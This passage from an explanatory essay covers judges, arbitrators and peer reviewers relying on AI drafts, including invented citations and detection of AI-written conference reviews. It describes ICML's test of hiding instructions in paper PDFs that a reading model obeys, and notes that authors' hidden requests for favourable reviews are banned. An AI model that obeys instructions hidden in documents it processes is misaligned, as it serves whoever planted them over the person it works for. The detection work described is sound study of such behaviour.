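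Both judges said they had taken appropriate action over the clerk and the intern, but did not say what it was. Neals strengthened his review procedure. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft, and his staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version. A check like this should catch an invented case, but it would not catch, and was not designed to catch, sound reasoning that the judge had never thought through.

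The judges addressed their letters to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which passed them to Grassley. The office told him that it had sent interim guidance to the federal courts on 31 July, eight days after both judges withdrew their rulings. The guidance warned against delegating decisions to AI and recommended that users verify everything AI produces.

### The appeal in the Mississippi case

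Wingate went on to grant a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law for longer, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. In August 2026 the court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether the case should go to another judge, according to News From The States. At the hearing, an appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed Wingate's decision (Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). That question reversed the burden in *Cojocaru*, where the party attacking the copied judgment had to show that the judge had not decided independently.

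On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered the case moved to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings a "botch job". The Fifth Circuit regards reassignment as an extraordinary step, and the panel found that the case met both of its tests for taking it, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Smith also found that *Cousins* did not exist, 15 months after a news site had questioned whether it did.

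The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Robinson compares this with the fines and disciplinary referrals that lawyers can face for filing invented citations. The panel also did not decide whether the law was constitutional, although it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to approach the question. In the meantime Mississippi can enforce the law again, so much of the harm from the errors fell on the plaintiffs, who had no part in them.

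The ruling is a weak precedent against AI drafts. Smith seems to have been more concerned with what the orders contained than with who had written them. He blamed the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for ignoring the governing law, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that he would have been gentler if a clerk had invented the parties without AI. He also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, apparently in pursuit of a policy agenda. Given these other objections, nobody can say what the panel would have done about the fabrications alone. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which set out the result, so only two of the three judges endorsed the reasoning.

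The fabrications were also mostly in the restraining order and its corrected version, which came before the injunction that the panel cancelled. The injunction may have been better prepared, but once a judge has signed invented facts and resisted explaining them, an appeal court has less reason to presume he weighed the rest of the case carefully.

### Why only the faulty drafts came to light

All of these rulings attracted attention because something had gone visibly wrong. The New Jersey and Mississippi rulings contained invented material, and the Esquel ruling contained a line that a chatbot had addressed to its user. If the intern's research had been accurate, Neals, let alone the defendants, would probably never have learned that ChatGPT had been used. The British tax case is a rare example of careful use becoming public, which happened because McNall disclosed it.

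The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often judges sign AI drafts. Suppose that models draft 1,000 rulings, that one in 20 contains an invented source, and that the losing side spots half of those. The public would learn of 25 rulings. It would also learn of 25 if models drafted only 100 rulings and half of them contained an invented source. The known cases alone therefore can't show whether AI drafting is rare and careless or common and mostly careful.

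Whether an error is found also depends on who loses, because the winner has little reason to look for mistakes in a favourable ruling. In New Jersey the losing side had a large law firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, and in Mississippi the losing side was the state. Both judges said they removed their flawed rulings partly to stop people without lawyers from relying on them. Those people would also be the least likely to notice that a cited case did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since checking costs less than an appeal, which is sensible for anyone with access to a legal database.

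The Volokh Conspiracy also interprets the Administrative Office as saying that it keeps no statistics on rulings withdrawn because of hallucinations, but the sentence it quotes is about the action judges take over suspect filings by lawyers and litigants. The office did not mention any count of withdrawn rulings, and I would be surprised if one existed.

Invented citations will also become a less reliable sign of model use as the tools improve. In the Québec tests, the five agents that looked up legal texts quoted the right passage word for word on all 50 questions, because the court had loaded the texts into them. Errors can wrongly suggest that a model was used, too. A footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals misidentifies the judge in the CorMedix case as Wingate, but that is no evidence that a model wrote the letter.

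A judge can issue an order drafted by AI even if no one in chambers uses AI. American judges still sign orders that the winning side's lawyers have written, as the judge did in *Anderson*. Grassley lists several lawyers whom courts have punished for filing citations that AI invented. If such a lawyer drafts an order containing an invented citation and the judge signs it unchecked, the citation becomes part of a court ruling. A ban on AI in chambers, such as the one Neals had, would not prevent this.

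## Can an arbitral award be set aside because a model wrote it?

The Fifth Circuit could cancel Wingate's injunction because of what his orders contained, without finding out who had written them. A court can seldom do the same with an arbitral award, because people who agree to arbitrate usually give up the right to appeal, and an arbitrator's mistake about the law normally stands. In Québec, courts will not review even an award that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". A losing party who suspects an AI draft therefore has to show that the reasons are not really the arbitrator's, since it gains little by showing that they are bad.

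The complaint that a model wrote the decision carries more weight in arbitration than in court. Litigants get whichever judge the court assigns, but the parties to an arbitration choose and pay a particular person, often for that person's expertise. If somebody or something else decides, the parties have not received what they agreed to.

### Grounds for challenging an award

Section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court cancel an award obtained by fraud or corruption, or one made by a biased arbitrator. It also covers misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence, and cases where arbitrators "exceeded their powers". Neither this list nor Québec's mentions AI, so a challenger has to rely on an existing ground. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, suggests how such a challenge might work in England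 and France.

| Place | Most promising ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties' agreement gave | No court has decided whether drafting with a model does this |
| Québec | The arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure | The breach must be significant, and the court weighs its effect on the award |
| England | A serious irregularity, such as relying on invented authorities that the parties never had a chance to address | The challenger must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without it |
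| France | The arbitrator departed from the mandate, which only a natural person may exercise | The challenger must show that the model effectively replaced the arbitrator |

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Québec ground for setting aside an award closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards. A ruling on the Québec ground may therefore influence courts elsewhere, although most also require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the result.

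### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, an American gamer, claimed that Valve had overcharged him by using its Steam store to monopolise the market, and that it had sold him a defective game. An arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association heard his claims together with those of 22 other customers. The hearing, in December 2024, took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator received the last brief on 23 December and issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour 15 days later, on 7 January.

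In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award. He argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by outsourcing his role to AI. He also complained that the arbitrator had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent and refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share.

According to the petition, the arbitrator told the parties during a break that he had once used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and also said that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. The award included statements about a cloud-gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft, competition for the Chinese market, and horror elements in Roblox, which LaPaglia said nobody had put in evidence. A clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyers gave ChatGPT the Roblox paragraph and asked whether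 a person or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy and incoherence suggested AI.

This evidence is weak. A person can easily write two pages a day, and someone who uses a chatbot for a club article need not use it for an award. ChatGPT could not look up whether it had written the paragraph, and people also write awkward, repetitive prose. The petition treated the Roblox sentence as a typical hallucination because Roblox is supposedly a children's game without horror, but Roblox is a platform where users publish their own games, including many horror games. LaPaglia's objection to facts from outside the record was stronger, since the parties never had a chance to answer them. But an arbitrator using a search engine could have made the same mistake, and it would have been just as unfair.

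Valve replied that LaPaglia's only purported evidence was the clerk's exchange with ChatGPT about one paragraph. It added that another arbitrator had recently punished LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting AI-fabricated citations. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* traced the words to an editor's note printed with the case in an old volume. Either a hurried lawyer or a model could have made that error.

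LaPaglia's most interesting legal argument relied on *Move, Inc. v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeals court set aside an award because one member of the panel was an impostor. The judges reasoned that nobody could determine whether he had influenced the others. If courts treated a model the same way, a challenger would have to prove only that it took part, not what it changed. But LaPaglia had not established even that, whereas the impostor in *Move* was known to have sat on the panel.

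Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on any of this. *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (LexisNexis, 2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. The judge also could not rely on the federal competition law at issue in the arbitration, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Badgerow* bars courts from looking through a petition to the underlying dispute. The remaining basis for jurisdiction, a dispute between citizens of different states, requires more than $75,000 to be at stake, and LaPaglia's case fell short. Other consumers with small claims will face the same obstacle and may have to try a state court.

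### Five authorities that did not exist

The evidence was much better in the Québec case. Centre de santé Osman, which houses adults in care on behalf of a Montréal health authority, claimed about C$1.2 million for the period before its first resident arrived in July 2022. A national agreement negotiated by ARIHQ, the association representing such homes, required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The authority, now part of Santé Québec, confirmed its refusal to pay in November 2021, but ARIHQ did not give notice until August 2024. The parties had to choose from a list of ten arbitrators, and the case went to Michel Jeanniot. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim as too late.

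To show that such deadlines are valid, the award cited an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. When the losing side looked them up, the reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases. Nobody could find the article, and SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. These were the only authorities Jeanniot used to support his own reasoning. The rest appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments.

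Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). He first rejected an argument that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy. He said that an arbitrator's legal error is not a reason to annul an award, and that in any case Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause in a building contract.

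Santé Québec argued that using AI is not a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that a significant breach of the agreed arbitration procedure is a ground, and that the parties were entitled to a decision from the arbitrator they had picked. He also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, which bars an arbitrator from discussing a pending decision with outsiders, and on the value of writing reasons as a check on first impressions. Arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants and translation tools, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting.

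Santé Québec also argued that, without an expert witness, the court should not conclude that AI had been used or even that the authorities were missing. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Looking up a reference number takes no expertise. Because every cited authority was fictitious, he thought it inevitable to conclude that Jeanniot's authority "was delegated and that he abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". In the Yukos case, Russia had hired two linguists without success.

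Sheehan limited the ruling, saying that an award may survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue, and that not every wrong reference is enough to set an award aside. He also noted that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a correct decision despite a procedural breach. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who could still find that the claim was late. Santé Québec does not appear to have appealed.

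### Did he delegate the decision or only the research?

Jeanniot later gave Global Arbitration Review an account that Mayer Brown quotes. He said he had drafted the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted he had not checked the authorities. The judgment doesn't mention any explanation from him.

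If this account is true, Jeanniot delegated the research but made the decision himself. Sheehan's inference cannot rule that out, because a model might have invented all five authorities whether it decided the whole case or only looked for support for a finished draft. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong, though the invented authorities do prove that Jeanniot did not check them.

That failure may be enough to justify the result. Besides listing the invented cases in footnotes, the award described what the Court of Appeal had supposedly confirmed, and an arbitrator who has not read a case cannot honestly report what it decided. Research that begins after the decision is also unlikely to change it. Sheehan thought the parties could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have made Jeanniot reconsider, and the judgment offers some support for this. The award called the deadline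 a valid forfeiture clause, but Sheehan held that only legislation can create a forfeiture period, and the court heard that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. But the real Court of Appeal decision about the building contract would have given Jeanniot decent support for the same outcome.

The judgment is also unclear about whether an arbitrator may delegate drafting. Sheehan says that the arbitrator should draft the decision, but then allows others to help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible. In one English translation, he says that the Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate the drafting of decisions to AI, but in another, posted by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, he says that it forbids them to delegate decision-making. The guideline he then quotes mentions only decision-making.

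An arbitrator who let a model choose the winner and write every word, then replaced any invented citations with real ones, would leave the losing side nothing to use in court. By his own account, Jeanniot did much less than that, yet the court set aside his award. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect an arbitrator's reliance on AI without glaring signs such as hallucinations. Jeffrey Hamera, an arbitration lawyer she interviewed, called the Québec case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator had been so careless. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they use AI. Such a record would protect an honest arbitrator, but the losing side would struggle to obtain it, as the party in *P v Q* found.

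No later challenge to an award on this ground appears to have succeeded. In the nearest case of 2026, India's Supreme Court threw out a company tribunal's ruling in the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects because the ruling relied on AI-generated precedents (Deccan Chronicle's *SC Throws Out NCLT Order for Relying on AI 'Hallucinated' Judgments* (2026)). That tribunal is a public body whose rulings can be appealed, so the case doesn't settle what a court should do about a private award.

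### What arbitral bodies allow

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, which publishes guidelines on AI, takes a fairly strict line in its commentary on LaPaglia's case, Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The commentary advises arbitrators to keep the reasoning, findings and final language their own, to verify every fact and citation, and to disclose any AI tool that materially helps with drafting. By his own account, Jeanniot would have fallen short on verification. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators in Britain and the arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce have also issued guidelines, according to Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*.

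Guidelines matter most when the parties adopt them. A Québec court asks whether the arbitrator followed the agreed procedure. If the parties agree at the start that the arbitrator will not use a model, or will disclose its use, breaking that agreement is a possible ground for annulment rather than only a breach of etiquette, though the parties would still have to find out about it.

The American Arbitration Association has gone furthest in the other direction, offering an "AI Arbitrator" since November 2025 for construction disputes that need no witness testimony. If the parties consent, the model analyses their documents and proposes an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, corrects where necessary and approves. Its competitor JAMS has been more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that JAMS offers AI transcription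 and has issued guidelines only for handling cases about AI systems.

On Jeanniot's account, a model did far less of the work in his award than it does in the association's service. Yet the service should be easier to defend in court. Both sides know what the model does and have agreed to it, so a losing party could hardly complain that using it departed from the agreed procedure. The party could still argue that the human arbitrator approved the draft without considering the case, and in France, where only a natural person may exercise an arbitrator's mandate, that argument could be enough to annul the award. If the association kept a copy of the proposed award and a court ordered its release, comparing it with the final award would show what the arbitrator had changed. But an unchanged draft could mean either that the arbitrator agreed with it or that nobody read it closely.

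## How much peer review do models write, and what have conferences done about it?

Courts and arbitration have yielded only individual cases, but researchers can study tens of thousands of peer reviews at once. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, which publishes its main results at large conferences rather than in journals. One of the biggest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), posts its reviews publicly online.

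Reviewers answer similar questions every year, so reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show how people wrote without it. The papers are also public, so a researcher can give a model a paper and the conference's instructions and see what kind of review it writes. To do the same for a court judgment, a researcher would need the whole case file.

### Estimating AI text without accusing anyone

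In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a conference's review text came from a language model without labelling individual reviews. They treated the full set of reviews as a mixture, (1 − a)P + aQ, where P describes how scientists write, Q describes how a model writes, and a is the share of the text that comes from the model.

They took P from older reviews that people had certainly written. For Q, they gave a model the review instructions and had it review papers. They then compared how often each adjective appeared in the two sets, because models overuse certain words. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, "commendable" was almost ten times as common as before, and "meticulous" was almost 35 times as common.

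Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by scientists, 10 of every 1,000 by the model, and 2 of every 1,000 in a new batch of reviews. If a is the share of sentences in the batch that the model wrote, then (1 − a) × 1 + a × 10 = 2, so a is one ninth, or about 11%. Liang and colleagues applied the same principle to all the non-technical adjectives at once. For each sentence x, they calculated P(x) and Q(x), the probability of its particular set of adjectives if a scientist or a model had written it. They then chose the value of a that gives the largest total of log((1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)) over all the sentences, which makes the whole collection most probable. They tested the method on mixtures they had made in known proportions.

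"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that a model had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. The estimate for ICLR 2024 was 10.6% of sentences. The paper found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and for those whose reviewers reported low confidence or never replied to the authors.

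These estimates are now out of date, since both the models and reviewers' habits have changed. The method also becomes less reliable over time, because people who read a lot of model output may start writing "meticulous" themselves, and their sentences would be counted as AI text. It can estimate how much review text is AI-written, but it can't be used to enforce a rule because it doesn't identify who used a model.

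### ICLR 2026

In November 2025, authors began sharing odd reviews of their ICLR 2026 submissions. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary, mentions a reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's opening remarks, much as the trial judge in Esquel left in a line the chatbot had addressed to its user.

Pangram, which sells a detector, then ran it on all the ICLR reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. There were about 75,800 reviews in total, according to daily.dev's summary of a news story in *Nature*. ICLR allowed reviewers to improve their writing with a model if they disclosed it, so a review that a model had only edited did not necessarily break any rule.

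Pangram has an obvious interest in these numbers, and Emi ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. As a control, the company ran its detector on human reviews from ICLR 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. But this control doesn't test how the detector handles text that a person wrote and a model then polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of reviews polished in this way as AI-generated, and they think the 21% may be too high.

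Polishing alone can't explain many of the "fully AI-generated" labels, though. If every ICLR reviewer had written their own review and only had a model polish it, an error rate of 3.1% would have produced about 2,350 of these labels, not 15,899. The larger doubt is about reviewers who wrote notes and had a model expand them. In a simulation of this by Saha and colleagues, the model turned notes averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679. Labeling such a review fully AI-generated overlooks the reviewer's contribution, but the review is still ghostwritten.

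Reviews with more AI involvement also gave papers higher scores. Emi infers that reviewers were letting models judge the papers, since using a model only to reword a review should not change its score. That may be right, but the data show only a correlation, and generous reviewers, or hurried ones who did not want to defend a rejection, may have used models more. Emi also mentions earlier analyses in which AI reviews scored papers more harshly.

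ICLR's rules for 2026 already required disclosure of language model use and held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, including text written by a model. After the complaints, the organisers announced that they would use detectors only to select reviews for further checking. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee a group of papers and their reviewers, would then check those reviews for problems. Reviewers responsible for false claims or fabricated citations could have their own papers rejected.

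Like the Fifth Circuit in Wingate's case, the organisers can act only on what a review contains. They would probably take no action over a ghostwritten review with no obvious falsehoods, even if the reviewer had never read the paper.

### Two policies at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using models in 2025. For 2026, when it received 24,661 papers, it decided to let people choose. The organisers surveyed past reviewers before deciding (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Only 74 of the 500 people they asked about the final options replied. Of those who replied, about 40% strongly preferred a total ban when acting as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred to use models. As authors, about half would have required a ban for their own papers.

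ICML therefore adopted two policies:

- The conservative policy prohibited any use of a language model in reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as spelling checkers.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, for questions to put to the authors, or for a draft. Even a summary of the paper was off limits.

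Authors could require that all reviewers of their paper be under the conservative policy, and they did so for about 29% of main-track papers. Reviewers also stated a preference, and ICML did not assign the conservative policy to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one. Reviewers who broke the conservative policy's ban had therefore either asked for that policy or said they could accept it.

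Agarwal and colleagues recognised that if reviewers may polish their text with a model, signs of AI in a review do not prove a violation. The organisers accepted that much of the permissive policy would depend on trust. They had a better way than a detector to enforce the conservative policy.

### The hidden-phrase test

ICML hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a person would not see but a model would read. It told the model to include two phrases in its review, which ICML had picked at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a model and pasted the answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases without noticing.

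Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the hidden-phrase test, and their paper, *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explains why its error rate can be known in advance. An ordinary detector judges style, so its mistakes depend on how people write, and it will repeatedly flag someone who naturally writes like a model. In the hidden-phrase test, the organisers draw the phrases at random. An honest reviewer doesn't know which phrases they drew, so a match can happen only by luck, and the odds depend mainly on the size of the dictionary they drew from.

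When a conference receives many reviews, even a small chance of a coincidental match can produce false accusations. One version that Rao and colleagues tested told the model to open its review with a particular five-word phrase, such as "This paper explores the key", chosen from 1,200 combinations. The chance that an honest reviewer would write the same opening is at most 1 in 1,200. Among 53,000 reviews, roughly the number ICML received under its conservative policy, that could mean as many as 44 false accusations.

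The relevant measure is therefore the family-wise error rate, the probability that a test wrongly flags at least one of all the reviews it checks. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put it at 1 in 10,000 for all the conservative-policy reviews together. They don't show their working, but the figure can be approximated. If every honest review happened to contain eight phrases from the dictionary, the probability that both of the paper's hidden phrases were among those eight would be (8 ÷ 170,000) × (7 ÷ 169,999), or about 1 in 516 million. Multiplying by 53,000 reviews gives about 1 in 10,000.

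This calculation accounts only for phrases that appear in a review by chance. A reviewer might also spot the instruction and mention the phrases, so a person checked every flagged case. Some flagged reviewers later wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done.

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, and ICML deleted them all. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews. The organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A flagged review shows that a model which had the paper supplied some of the text, but not that the model chose the score.

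ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to hide instructions to models in their papers, and ICLR treats a hidden request for a favourable review as attempted collusion. The organisers' own instruction asked only for two harmless phrases, but it also relied on models obeying text hidden in a paper.

### What the test missed

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the test was easy to evade. Reviewers could read about it for almost the whole review period, and could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's answer. In ICML's own trials, most models obeyed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The test also could not detect reviewers who asked a model to polish their draft without giving it the paper.

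A survey after the conference suggests how many violations the test missed. In July 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues collected 1,486 anonymous replies from people who had reviewed for ICML or overseen reviewers (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model anyway. If the same share of the roughly 11,000 reviewers ICML had placed under that policy used one, that would be about 2,500 people, five times as many as the test identified. Before the conference, the organisers' surveys had suggested that disobedience would be "non-negligible, but not rampant".

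Compliance was no better under the permissive policy. Of the 425 reviewers who said they had worked under it, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it expressly banned. About 15% had asked a model for the paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had it draft an outline or parts of the review. The policy did not clearly allow or forbid using a model to expand notes into full text, which 23% had done. This kind of ghostwriting is also the hardest for detectors to classify.

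Fewer than one in ten eligible reviewers replied, and those ICML had rated as its best were overrepresented. The researchers also excluded reviewers whom the conference had already found in violation. People have little reason to falsely admit breaking a rule, even anonymously, so these rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Reviewers often blamed their workload. ICML's submissions had almost quadrupled since 2023, and several reviewers wrote that they had relied on a model more than they intended because they felt overwhelmed.

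In the survey, 82.6% of the reviewers who had used a model said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. About one in six did not say so, even though ICML had made every reviewer fully responsible for the content. One respondent wrote of sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

ICML took 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either a ban on AI use or a permissive policy, and randomly assigned them to one or the other. Kim and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each group. It classed 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35% under the permissive policy. Even allowing for the detector's errors, the ban seems to have deterred some reviewers, though many seem to have used AI anyway. Kim and colleagues also found that the choice of policy made almost no difference to which papers were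 accepted.

### Rejecting papers because of a reviewer's conduct

ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, which it calls reciprocal reviewing. The test flagged 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were reciprocal reviewers. ICML rejected the 497 papers that had nominated them, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of their quality. No paper had nominated the other 108 reviewers, and ICML at most discarded their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

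ICML had warned reviewers that their own submissions could be rejected if they broke the policy, and all 398 had agreed to the ban. There is also a reasonable argument for penalizing co-authors. A paper gets several reviews in return for its authors' work as reviewers, so if the nominated author doesn't do that work properly, the whole team has failed to do its share. Because reviewers are unpaid, a penalty that didn't affect anything they cared about would deter few of them.

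But the co-authors could not have prevented the violation, because ICML told only the reviewer which policy applied and its confidentiality rules barred reviewers from showing colleagues the papers they were assessing. A doctoral student could lose their most important publication of the year because a supervisor had been careless, much as the Mississippi plaintiffs bore the consequences of Wingate's errors.

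The penalty also depended on whether a reviewer had broken a promise, and bore little relation to how much of the judgment they had given away. Someone under the ban who uploaded the paper and asked a model to tidy up a finished review could lose a paper. Under the permissive policy, the same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews, almost twice the rate under the ban, and ICML took no action, even though some of those reviewers may have asked the model for its verdict. ICML had good reason not to act, because that policy allowed uploading a paper and the phrases alone could not distinguish permitted from prohibited use.

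Suspending the reviewer from submitting papers the following year would have been fairer. Future co-authors might lose a collaborator, but they would know before they started. Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another big conference in the field, has tried a milder penalty that also affects co-authors, though for lateness rather than AI use. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* explains that area chairs who are late with their reports, and everyone who has written a paper with them for the conference, cannot see the reviews of their own papers until the reports are done.

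### What other conferences and journals did

Kim and colleagues compared the rules that conferences and journals applied to reviewers in 2025 and 2026. They fall into four rough groups.

| What reviewers may do with a model | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision), AISTATS 2026 (AI and statistics) |
| Improve the language of their review | CHI (human-computer interaction), *Nature*, *PNAS* |
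| Also get help with background or with checking a proof | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review (language technology) |
| Most things, if they disclose it and take responsibility | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language models) |

Journals mostly belong to the second group. Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the clarity and structure of a report they have written themselves, but tells them not to share the manuscript with AI tools. Such a rule is hard to enforce because no detector that Saha and colleagues tested could reliably tell a polished review from one that a model wrote. Journals are also less likely to discover violations, because many never publish their reviews.

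ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original assessment, in their own words, and what they typed into the model. This gives organisers an original to compare with the final review, which a detector cannot provide. Comparison with an original also exposed the copying in *Cojocaru*. Organisers may reject all of a reviewer's papers if the final review departs substantially from the original. A dishonest reviewer could still hide the model's involvement or have it write the "original" as well. ICLR forbids both, but would need a detector or a careless mistake to discover a violation.

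For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS invited reviewers to join an experiment that randomly assigns them, paper by paper, to work alone, to use a model freely or to use it with structured guidance. The model runs inside the conference's own reviewing website, which logs every exchange. The researchers replace all names with random codes, so they can learn how reviewers use the model but can't discipline any of them. Some people in Kim and colleagues' survey wanted conferences to provide such a tool permanently and monitor it. That would let conferences see honest use, but it wouldn't stop reviewers from using ChatGPT outside the website.

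Other organisers have focused more on the quality of reviews than on who wrote them. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a trial in which software flags possible faults in a review, whoever wrote it, and offers suggestions rather than verdicts. A disclosure rule alone may not be enough, even when reviewers obey it. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that PREreview, a site where researchers publicly review papers that no journal has yet published, has had to revise its policy because some reviews seemed to involve undeclared AI use, and because other reviewers declared their use properly but published several reviews very quickly.

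AI reviews are also getting harder to criticize for their quality. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. If that holds up, the remaining complaint about a ghostwritten review is that authors and editors believed they were getting a particular person's judgment.

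The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence avoided that deception by giving each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Emi suggests that organisers could also compare such a review with the human reviews to see whether they add anything to it. They could do this without knowing who wrote the human reviews, and a reviewer who had merely pasted in a model's answer would have little to add.

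## May an examiner let a model mark the work or write the report?

An examiner often only has to give a mark. A language model can propose the mark, write the comments that explain it, or do both. If it only proposes the mark, there is no text whose style could reveal its use. Outsiders then have little chance of catching improper use, so examining relies more than judging or peer review does on rules about who must do the work.

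### Public examinations and coursework

England's awarding organisations, such as exam boards, issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 their regulator, Ofqual, told them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking, and that it also worried about bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody could account for. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition behind the rule, in which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, and *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reports that the approach has not changed.

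Ofqual objects to some kinds of computer marking, but not all. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the regulator, compares several kinds of software. An older marking engine scores features that its designers chose and always gives the same answer the same mark, and experts can trace how it reached that mark. A general-purpose language model may mark the same answer differently the next time, and even its developers can't easily explain a particular mark. Better models may resolve Ofqual's worry about accuracy, but they still wouldn't meet a rule that requires a person.

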